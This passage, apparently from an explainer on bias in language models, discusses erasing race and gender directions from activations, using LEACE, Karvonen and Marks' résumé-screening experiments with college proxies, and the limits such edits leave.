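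d − (d · u) u

This is zero only if u is parallel to d, and dividing the coordinates by their standard deviations usually turns u away from d. For example, if d is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, u points along (1, 0.5). The edit subtracts (1.2, 0.6) from the difference and leaves (−0.2, 0.4), about 32% of its original length. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, unequal averages mean that some linear classifier can beat a constant guess. LEACE avoids this by moving activations along d itself. (Editing race and gender together adds a smaller error if the two directions aren't perpendicular, as in Schmidt's double removal.)

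A model doesn't necessarily use all the information that can be recovered from its activations, and the hiring gaps did nearly vanish. Karvonen and Marks explicitly aimed to change decisions, not to erase all information about race and gender. But training a new system on the edited activations, or fine-tuning the edited model, could bring the bias back, as happened when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on BERT's biographies.

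Karvonen and Marks also tested proxies, which are details that reveal an attribute without stating it. They removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, signalled Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory signalled White ones. With anti-bias instructions alone, the open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the gaps in this test and the top-10% test reached 7.6 points. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in most cases, although its directions came from prompts that didn't use colleges as a signal.

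This suggests that the models convert a college into something close to the race direction before they decide. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, so race may not explain all of the original gap.

A model may also rely on proxies for gender without using the gender direction, which was Gonen and Goldberg's worry about programs that screen job applications. Suppose a model marks applicants down for career breaks, and women have more of them. It would accept fewer women without representing anyone's gender, and removing the gender direction would change nothing. The hiring experiments can't detect this, because both versions of each résumé contain the same career breaks. Detecting it would require comparing acceptance rates for real men and women, whose résumés differ in more than the name.
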